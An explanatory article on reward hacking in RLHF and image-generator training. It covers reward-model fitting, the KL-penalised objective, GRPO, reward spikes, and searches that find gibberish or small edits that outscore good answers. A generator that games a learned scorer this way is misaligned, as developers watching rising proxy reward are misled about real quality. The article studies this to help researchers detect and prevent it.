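# How generators exploit learned reward models, and when this is reward hacking

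## How a generator is trained against a learned reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers of language models and image generators use reward models in place of human judges because no team of people could rate every output of a training run. The model that writes the answers or draws the pictures is called the generator (or the policy, in papers on reinforcement learning), and training adjusts it to raise its scores. For language models, the usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all used.

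A reward model makes errors, including overrating some answers, and a generator trained to score highly can end up producing those answers. People in the field commonly call this reward hacking. Whether the name fits depends partly on how the term is defined and partly on how the training works.

### From comparisons to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes the training loop for a small task, summarising Reddit posts. The researchers started with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. They collected several summaries of each post, from this model and other sources, and paid labellers to pick the better of each pair. They fitted a reward model to these choices, then trained the summarising model to get higher scores from it. The cycle could then repeat with new comparisons. Throughout training, researchers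 use a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, to measure how far the generator has moved from it.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the loop to instructions of every kind and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was trained from, about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. So a reward model can be wrong in places and still guide a fair amount of training well.

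The reward model usually starts as a language model too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design, in which a small extra layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number.

Labellers supply only choices, though, and training needs numbers. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests that goes back to 1929 and that statisticians also use to rank tennis players. It gives every item a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score *r* turns this into:

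P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the model. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. If the labeller picked B, the training program makes a larger correction, raising B's score and lowering A's.

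### What the comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the answers written by labellers averaged zero. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt also cancels out, and the comparisons don't determine whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good proof. This does little harm in training, where the generator has to choose among answers to one prompt at a time.

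A more important gap arises when no comparisons link some of the items being scored. Two chess leagues whose members never play each other have no common ranking, however many games each league plays. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for a common ranking, that a chain of comparisons connects the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies this to reward models. If labellers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data gives no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. The same is true among answers to a single prompt. If no labeller saw an answer that repeats one flattering sentence forty times, no comparison bears on it directly. A chess rating table would have no entry for a player without games, but a reward model is a function of the text, so it still returns a number, extrapolated from features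 that helped it predict the labellers' choices in its training data. This problem is hard to remove because scoring new text is the reason for building a reward model.

Even unlimited data would leave some error, because a single score per answer implies a single ranking, and preferences can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ten items have 45 pairwise probabilities, but a Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters with which to fit them. Fang and colleagues also note that an item that wins every comparison has no finite best score, because the fit keeps improving as its score rises. Developers limit such scores by penalising large values, and often just by stopping training early. According to Lambert, the most common choice is a single pass through the data.

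### The training objective

With the reward model fixed, training looks for the generator that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer produced by the generator, π is the generator and π_ref is the reference model. The first term is the average score over prompts and the generator's answers. The second term penalizes the generator for drifting from the reference model. KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the generator and its probability under the reference model, averaged over the generator's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it is measured in nats. β sets the penalty per nat.

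Suppose the generator now gives an answer 20 times as often as the reference model did. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for each such answer is about 0.3. A score advantage of 2 far exceeds this penalty, but an advantage of 0.1 is too small to offset it.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for penalizing divergence from the reference model. The penalty keeps the generator from collapsing onto one stock answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind that the reward model was trained on, where there is some basis for trusting its scores. The penalty depends only on distance, so it is the same for an excellent new answer and a worthless one if they are equally unlike what the reference model would have written.

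### Ways of raising the score

The simplest method, best-of-n, involves no training. It samples n answers to a prompt from the reference model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. This selection still shifts the distribution of outputs, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went as far as n = 60,000, which still reaches only about 10 nats. Best-of-n can return only answers that the reference model would have written on its own, given enough tries.

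Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator samples answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. This repeats many thousands of times, with each round starting from where the last one ended. For years the standard algorithm was PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The reward model gives one score to a whole answer, but a language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), so PPO has to work out how much credit each token gets. To do this, it trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the final score from a partial answer. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the result was than that prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. It also clips each update, so that once a token's probability has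 moved slightly from its previous value, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective.

The clip limits how far one step can move the generator from a recent version of itself, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference model. Without the penalty, many small steps can still take the generator far from the reference model, and Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence then grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised.

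PPO's value model is often as large as the generator, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm that does without it, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For each prompt the generator writes a group of answers, and every answer's advantage is its score relative to the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary offset that Bradley–Terry scores carry from prompt to prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that the method is well suited to a reward model trained on comparisons. But dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between scores, so scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 produce the same four advantages. The update is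 therefore as strong when the scores in a group barely differ as when they differ widely, even if the small differences are only noise.

The weight on the drift penalty, β, also varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used GRPO with β at 0.001 to train the reasoning model R1, and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the generator every 400 steps. Under that schedule, the penalty restrains only recent drift, and no fixed reference limits the generator's total distance from the original model.

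Image generators can be trained more directly. An image is a grid of continuous values, and the reward model is a differentiable function of them, so its gradient gives the direction in which to change every pixel to raise the score. Backpropagating through the steps that produced the image then gives a correction for each of the generator's parameters. The simple form of this method doesn't work for text, because sampled tokens are discrete. Following the gradient is efficient because it gives a direction of improvement, whereas PPO and GRPO use only each answer's score. But that direction depends on how the score responds to very small changes in the image, which labellers never judged, since they only compared finished images.

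### Proxy reward, gold reward and true preference

The proxy reward is the score that training increases, which in everything above is the reward model's score. Researchers need a separate measure to tell whether a higher proxy reward means better answers, but asking people at every stage of training costs too much. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. This gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised generators against the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's score throughout. The gold reward comes from a stronger model that the generator is never optimised against. But the gold model is also learned and makes errors, so a gap between proxy and gold reward shows a divergence from the gold model's scores, which may not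 match human judgments.

True preference is what people would choose by some stated standard, such as considered judgement with enough time and information. The labels are only a rough record of it. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted those of other labellers about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also had labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which the team said was what it really cared about. The finished generator was therefore judged by a different standard from the one the reward model had learned. Stiennon and colleagues reported a similar problem in an earlier project, where labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. They responded by giving labellers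 detailed instructions and constant feedback, which raised agreement between labellers and researchers to 77%, slightly above the researchers' agreement with each other (73%).

The labels can misrepresent what people would want on reflection, and the reward model can mispredict the labels. If hurried labellers prefer confident answers, even a reward model that has learned this preference correctly will give scores that differ from considered judgement.

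Under Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Lambert distinguishes the resulting failure, overoptimisation, from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on fresh examples of its task, whereas an overoptimised generator scores higher even on new prompts, but the score is no longer a good measure of what was intended. As a working definition, reward hacking occurs when training moves a generator towards outputs that score higher but serve the intended purpose no better, or worse. The formal definitions are stricter.

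### Learned scorers and exact checkers in 2026

For tasks with a checkable answer, many developers have dropped the learned reward model. Instead, a program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. The rest of the training setup can stay the same. *DéjàQ* (2026), for example, uses the same objective, including the KL penalty, with the checker's output in place of r. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the language model's reinforcement-learning data had an unambiguous programmatic check, so its developers never had to train a reward model, whose noise might have swamped the training signal. DeepSeek-AI used rules for maths, coding and logic because it had seen reward hacking of learned reward models in large training runs.

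The same company kept learned scorers for helpfulness and safety, because no program can check those. It trained the helpfulness scorer on 66,000 pairs, which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared in place of people. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure tended to lead to reward hacking. The field still uses programs to check what they can and learned scorers for the rest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly is not. Learned scorers therefore remain in use for conversation, writing, safety and the look of images. Sometimes the scorer is a language model that grades against a written list of criteria.

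An exact checker also differs from the goal. A program can pass every test in a suite and still have a bug that the tests miss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts checkers as proxies, along with reward models, because a checker that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation.

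## Reward spikes and why learned scorers have them

A reward model can be slightly wrong about many ordinary answers, or badly wrong about outputs that almost never occur. A reward spike is a set of outputs that meets three conditions:

- The reference model rarely produces any of them.
- The reward model gives them high scores.
- Their true quality is low.

The conditions exclude outputs that are rare, high-scoring and good, which are the improvements developers hope training will find. They also exclude rare, bad outputs that score low, as most random strings do, because training moves away from them. Common bad outputs with high scores are excluded because labellers would come across them, and the next round of comparisons could correct the scores. Rarity has to apply to the set as a whole, since even a sensible paragraph has almost no chance of appearing word for word twice. Papers on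 the subject also use the terms "sharp maxima" and "adversarial examples", with slightly different definitions.

### Spikes and slopes

A broad slope is a milder error, in which the reward model somewhat overrates a trait that many ordinary outputs have. HPSv2 and PickScore, two widely used reward models for images, have opposite slopes. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that training one such model with HPSv2 made its images too bright, too finely detailed and unnaturally vivid. PickScore gave higher scores to dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. Reward models for text similarly overrate length and flattery.

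A slope is fairly easy to detect. If people rate a thousand outputs from the reference model, the bright pictures will have higher scores than their ratings justify. The same check would miss a spike, because the thousand outputs would probably not contain one.

The far end of a slope can meet all three conditions for a spike, since an extremely bright picture is rare, high-scoring and bad. But the score climbs gradually on the way there, whereas a typical spike is a steep rise in a small region.

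### What "narrow" means

The distance between two images is the size of the difference between their pixel values, so a spike is narrow if a small change to the pixels, perhaps too small to see, brings the score back down.

Text has no equally good measure of distance. Adding the word "not" can reverse an answer's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this difficulty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, when they apply ideas about sharpness to language models. For text, it is more practical to call a spike narrow when the reference model gives it very little probability.

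That probability can be extremely small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that score highly on the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. Their best sequence had a natural log probability of −1,339.7 under an ordinary chat model. Averaged over a context of 133 tokens, that is about 10 nats per token, or a chance of roughly 1 in 24,000 for each one. The chat model chooses from 32,000 tokens, so the sequence was nearly as improbable as a string of random tokens.

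Text can also be improbable while staying close to something fluent, such as an answer full of typing errors. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how reward models handle such text. They took 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three worse ones that the reward model had correctly ranked below it. A program made small edits to the worse answers, such as swapping characters or replacing words, and kept the edits that raised the score. Depending on the kind of edit, 93% to 99% of the worse answers ended up scoring above the good one. This took 49 to 98 edits on average, so the small edits often added up to a considerable change.

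### Why spikes exist

Reward models learn from few comparisons relative to the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^51 possible ten-token answers. The number of possible 512 by 512 pixel images, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, has almost two million digits. Preference datasets hold only thousands or millions of pairs. An absurdly high score for an output outside the dataset adds nothing to the training loss.

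More data narrows the gap only slightly. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an image reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. Its developers also varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added random noise, to make the scores less sensitive to these details. They still combined the model with a separate penalty for the reward hacking they had observed. Some of that behaviour may have come from slopes, so the penalty doesn't prove that spikes remained.

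The comparisons also don't determine which features a reward model should use. Suppose accurate answers in the training data also tend to be well punctuated and on topic. Many weightings of these features would predict the labels about equally well but give very different scores to an answer that is well punctuated and meaningless. Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when models trained in the same way do equally well on test data like their training data but behave differently on other data.

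Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models disagree when only their random seeds differ. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, each with a different seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest of these models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

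Some of those disagreements could be near-ties, but a second result is harder to dismiss. The researchers took the answers that one reward model had ranked top and scored them with the other models. They could expect lower scores, because choosing the top of 16 answers by an imperfect score favours answers which that score overrates. However, models from the same pretraining run as the first model scored these answers higher than models from other runs did. Part of the error therefore came from the pretraining seed, before the model had seen any preference data. Disagreement also increased when the researchers trained a generator against one of the models, especially with a weak KL penalty.

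Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched a small space of answers completely instead of sampling from it. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The rankings differed strikingly, even between models from the same developer. The smallest model's top answers were sensible enough, including "love", "felicity" and "wonder". However, one-token answers leave little room for spikes, and a complete search becomes impossible once answers are a few tokens longer.

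In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to look for longer answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. They found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, one to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and one to answers without punctuation. Answers that fooled one model rarely fooled the others.

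Averaging several reward models should shrink spikes that occur in different places in different models. An error of 10 points in one of five models adds only 2 points to their average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking when the models' errors are independent and not biased in one direction, but errors that the models share remain. Eisenstein and colleagues found several shared errors, including one that led assistants to overuse stock answer formats. These look more like slopes than spikes, which makes sense, since a bias in the labels affects every model trained on them. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a stranger shared error: a range of image reward models all tended to overrate pictures with visible artefacts, and combining reward models only partly solved the problem.

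### The comparison with adversarial examples

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. A change to the pixels that no person would notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, even if the classifier is very accurate on ordinary pictures. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

Like an image classifier, a reward model is a network trained on limited data, and Tamber and colleagues treat the generator as its adversary. But someone attacking a classifier usually starts from a real picture and stays within a fixed distance of it, whereas a generator in training can move as far as the KL penalty allows. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, while a reward model's score can keep rising, so the largest errors offer the largest gains. The generator can exploit these errors without anyone intending it to, because training reinforces high-scoring outputs even when the score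 is a mistake.

The usual defence for classifiers is to train them on adversarial examples. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models this way, using several types of edit at once. The success rate of simple typing errors and word swaps fell from 93% to 63%. Word replacements suggested by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time, although they now took 83 edits on average, up from 49.

### Sharpness in image reward models

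Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, use the comparison with adversarial examples to explain reward hacking in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it in steps. They proposed that a reward model is least reliable where its score changes steeply with the pixels, and defined an indicator of this sharpness:

S1 = average over images x of [ r(x) − min r(x + ε) ], with ‖ε‖ < ρ

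Here r is the reward model, ε is a change to the image and ρ is the largest size of change allowed. S1 is the average drop in score when each image moves to the lowest-scoring point within ρ of it. Finding that point exactly takes a lot of computation, so Kim and Sim instead take one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

Suppose image A scores 5 and its lowest-scoring neighbour scores 4.9, while image B scores 8 and its lowest-scoring neighbour scores 3. The drops are 0.1 and 5, so the reward is much sharper around B. If people can barely see the difference between B and its neighbour, the two pictures must be almost equally good, so at least one of their scores is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, but it doesn't establish which score is wrong. The reward model could be overrating B or underrating its neighbour.

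To test the idea, Kim and Sim fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its HPSv2 score and tracked S1 throughout. They couldn't ask people to judge every image, so they used PickScore and another reward model, ImageReward, as substitutes. As sharpness rose, both scores tended to fall, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward.

Their remedy is to train on a flattened reward, which replaces each image's score with the lowest score in its neighbourhood:

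flattened r(x) = min r(x′), over all images x′ within distance ρ of x

In the example, ordinary training would favour B, which scores 8 to A's 5, but under the flattened reward A scores higher, by 4.9 to 3. The method also applies the same flattening to the generator's parameters, by scoring the image that a slightly altered generator would have produced. It doesn't retrain the reward model.

Kim and Sim added flattening to four existing training methods. The table gives their results for two of these on one set of test prompts. HPSv2.1 is a version of the scorer used in training.

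| Generator | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| DRTune, flattened | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.903 |

Flattening improved every score, greatly for AlignProp but only slightly for DRTune. (The last ImageReward figure is 1.452 in the paper's main table, but 0.903 in its text and a later table.) Scores also rose on three larger generators.

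These results are weaker evidence about human preference than they may appear, because PickScore and ImageReward are themselves reward models. Kim and Sim acknowledge that these models can stand in for human preference only if their weaknesses differ from those of the model used in training. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) suggests that HPSv2 and many other image scorers may share biases, in which case an image could get undeserved high scores from all of them. HPSv2 also favors bright, busy pictures while PickScore favors dim, simple ones, so training on HPSv2 could lower PickScore just by gradually making pictures brighter, without any reward spike. The correlations also come from successive points in training, and two quantities that both drift over time will correlate whether or not one causes the other. A comparison by 17 human raters supported the method, but Kim and Sim say it was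 too small to be conclusive.

The AlignProp figures also cast doubt on whether plain AlignProp was exploiting spikes in HPSv2. Its HPSv2 score barely rose, whereas exploiting spikes should have produced a high score and poor pictures. Flattening raised the score by another 7 points, so it may simply have made the training work better.

Ackermann and colleagues found firmer evidence linking sharpness to error in language models. They used a large reward model as the gold reward for Reddit summaries and fitted a smaller model to its labels. They then trained a generator against the smaller model in several stages, resetting the reference model between stages. Within each stage, as the region around the generator's parameters became flatter, the smaller model scored the generator's current answers more accurately.

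However, Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward model could be wrong in flat regions, and that favouring flatness might then cause reward hacking. They knew of no such case, but a scorer that overrates bright pictures across a wide range of brightness comes close, and flattening would do little to correct it.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The clearest demonstration of spikes in text comes from Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that a reward model would score highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For 100 prompts, they compared the gibberish with answers written by GPT-5 and with strings of random tokens:

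| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gibberish found by the search | +43.78 |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 |

All 800 pieces of gibberish scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They consisted of repeated fragments, bits of code and words from several languages, and their low quality is obvious without human raters. A second reward model, built on a different language model, also scored the gibberish higher on average, at +14.81 compared with +8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

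The high scores come from particular patterns, which are rare even among meaningless strings and took a search to find. None of the 800 random strings beat GPT-5's answer, so the true success rate of random strings is probably below 0.4%. Random tokens are about as unfamiliar as text can be, so this result rules out the simpler explanation that the reward model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar.

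In another version of the experiment, the researchers removed the last 256 of the gibberish's 2,048 tokens and scored the rest. The average score fell from more than +30 to about +7. Removing an eighth of a meaningless text can't have made it much worse, so the drop shows how narrow the high-scoring region is.

### Does this matter for ordinary training?

Unlike ordinary training, the search by Zhang and colleagues looked outside normal language from the beginning, with text that initially averaged −18.15, and had no KL penalty. An ordinary generator starts from fluent text, and its training can reinforce only what it produces, so a sequence with a log-probability of −1,339.7 will never turn up by chance.

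The KL penalty would also outweigh the reward gained from most gibberish. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a generator that gave the sequence they had found as its answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the reference model, would gain about 0.026 in average reward and diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats. With β at 0.02, the penalty would be 0.27, ten times the gain. The gain would exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.002. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found scores about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, but it is 2,048 tokens long. At 10 nats per token, it would add over 20,000 nats of divergence, and the gain would exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.0013. The actual divergence is probably lower, since repeated text is easy for language models to predict.

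This protection fails if a reward model's largest errors are not rare enough. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t falls as 1/t³, a heavy tail. A generator that produces errors of size 1,000 once in every 1,000 answers gains 1 point of average reward, with a penalty of about 0.014 nats. If it instead produces errors of size one million once in every million answers, the gain is the same and the penalty is about 0.00003 nats. The average reward can therefore rise arbitrarily high with almost no penalty, while the answers get no better. If the chance falls exponentially, as e^(−t), the same gain carries a penalty of about 1 nat however large the errors are.

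After proving the general result, Kwa and colleagues examined real reward models and found that the scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. This is reassuring about the errors a generator would meet early in training, but it is little evidence about spikes, because a sample of that size would almost certainly miss them.

Experiments with more ordinary training give mixed results. Bukharin and colleagues trained generators for three times as long as was useful, then had people compare pairs of answers that the reward model had ranked. People reversed the reward model's ranking in 18% to 24% of cases, compared with 79% to 100% for the deliberate search. Replacing words with synonyms led to reversals in 13% to 20% of cases, nearly as many as the overlong training. In a related experiment with a gold reward model, the overtrained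 generator's answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

Ordinary training can go much further wrong without a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained small language models on school maths problems, with another language model grading the answers. The grades rose sharply while the answers filled up with needless brackets and HTML tags. One generator solved 37.5% of the test problems before training and 1.9% afterwards. When trained with a KL penalty instead, the same generator solved 55.5%. The grader was a prompted language model rather than a reward model trained on comparisons, so the result may not carry over exactly. But the generator started with fluent text, and no one designed the training to find nonsense. Some developers have recently dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues warn that doing the same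 with learned scorers risks reward hacking.

Weak spots in reward models seem to have some effect even with the penalty in place. Tamber and colleagues trained generators against ordinary reward models and against versions hardened with adversarial examples, with β at 0.01 or 0.02. Generators trained against the hardened models drifted less from the reference model. In one typical comparison, a separate language model preferred their answers 46% of the time and the other generator's 39% of the time, with the rest ties. This modest gain suggests that generators trained against ordinary reward models were exploiting some of these errors without collapsing into gibberish.

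A sensible starting point protects image generators less when they are trained on the reward model's gradient, because the gradient can lead them towards images they have never produced.

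## Why optimisation drives a generator into the spikes

At the start of training, a generator may hit a given reward spike only once in thousands or millions of outputs, yet by the end nearly all its outputs may land there. Much of this happens because the training objective raises an output's probability exponentially with its score. The rest comes from how reinforcement learning samples outputs and makes the best-scoring ones more common.

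### What the objective favours

For a single prompt, the training objective (average score minus the KL penalty) is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π0(y))

Here π(y) and π0(y) are the probabilities of output y under the generator and the reference model, and r(y) is its proxy reward. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one output to another can't help, so an extra sliver must be worth the same everywhere. Differentiating with respect to π(y) puts that worth at r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) − β. Setting this equal to a constant and rearranging gives

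π(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation appears in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which describes the result as exponentially tilting the reference model by the reward. The arbitrary offset in Bradley–Terry scores drops out, since adding a constant to every score just changes Z.

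With β at 1, each extra point of score multiplies an output's probability, relative to the others, by 2.7. The factor is 7.4 with β at 0.5 and about 22,000 at 0.1, so an output's initial rarity matters much less when β is small. An output that starts out a million times rarer than another becomes equally likely once its score is higher by β × log(1,000,000), or 13.8β. At DeepSeekMath's setting of 0.04, the required difference is only 0.55 points. Long gibberish still starts out too improbable to become equally likely.

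Replacing the reference model partway through training, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1, weakens the restraint. Suppose a model is trained to the optimum, becomes the new reference model and is then trained again. Each round multiplies every probability by exp(r/β), so four rounds at β = 2 produce the same model as one round at β = 0.5.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained generator is the posterior. On this view, a spike is false evidence that the update gives full weight, because a score doesn't indicate how much data supports it.

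### Three outputs worked through

Suppose a generator has only three kinds of output:

| Output | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Spike | 0.001 | 6 | −3 |

The reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of what the reference model produces. The formula then gives these optimal generators:

| | Before training | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
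|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 75.7% | 44.2% | 0.5% |
| Good | 9.9% | 22.6% | 35.9% | 3.2% |
| Spike | 0.1% | 1.7% | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.204 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 5.84 |
| Mean true value | 0.195 | 0.40 | 0.12 | −2.82 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 6.55 |

Training works as intended at β = 2, where good outputs more than double their share and the spike is too rare to do much harm. Mean true value peaks at about 0.44 near β = 1.5. Below roughly β = 1.03, the generator is worse than before training, and at β = 0.5 the spike has displaced good outputs as well as ordinary ones. Proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who watched only proxy reward would see steady progress.

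The columns compare separate optima, but they can also roughly represent stages in one run. Gao and colleagues, who measured a similar rise and fall in gold reward, found that a KL penalty affected gold reward much as stopping training early would, so a weaker penalty resembles a longer run. They cautioned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

### The first lucky draw

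The formula describes the best possible generator, whether or not training can find it. PPO and GRPO learn only from outputs that the generator samples, so it has to sample a spike before they can reinforce it. A spike with a probability of 0.001 appears in about one in 125 groups of eight answers, which is often enough for a run with hundreds of prompts in each batch to reinforce it. If its probability stayed the same, a spike with a probability of one in a billion would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 2.5 million samples. But the probability often changes during training, because all outputs depend on the same parameters. For example, training that lengthens answers in general also makes absurdly long ones more likely.

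Once the spike has appeared, its height matters surprisingly little to GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight score a and the eighth scores a + h. The group's mean is a + h/8, so the winner is 7h/8 above it. The standard deviation is √7 × h/8. Dividing one by the other gives

winner's advantage = (7h/8) / (√7 × h/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The height h cancels out, and each of the other answers gets −0.38. The standard deviation here uses a divisor of eight, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). With a divisor of seven, the winner gets 2.47 instead. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on group size and on how varied the rewards are.

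A spike's height does matter when the group also contains a good answer. In a group with six ordinary answers scoring 0, a good one scoring 2 and a spike scoring 6, the advantages are −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so training still reinforces the good answer a little. If the spike scored 60, the good answer's advantage would be −0.29, and training would make it less common even though it is better than six of the others.

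Lambert describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to prompts whose answers all score about the same. Dropping it weakens the signal from hard prompts where only a few answers succeed. With a learned reward model, another drawback is that a spike ten times as tall then gets ten times the advantage.

After the generator first draws a spike, reinforcement makes the spike more common, so it appears in more groups and is reinforced more often. If k of the eight answers are spikes and the rest tie at a lower score, each spike has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k). The sum of the spikes' advantages is largest when k is four, so the push towards the spike is strongest when it makes up half the outputs. When all eight answers are spikes with the same score, every advantage is zero, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, pulls the generator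 back.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this amplification in 325 training runs on programming problems. The generators could exploit loopholes in a programmed checker rather than a learned reward model, but the sampling works in the same way. The paper defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheated. Generators that cheated more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times, as one would expect if onset depends heavily on a few early draws.

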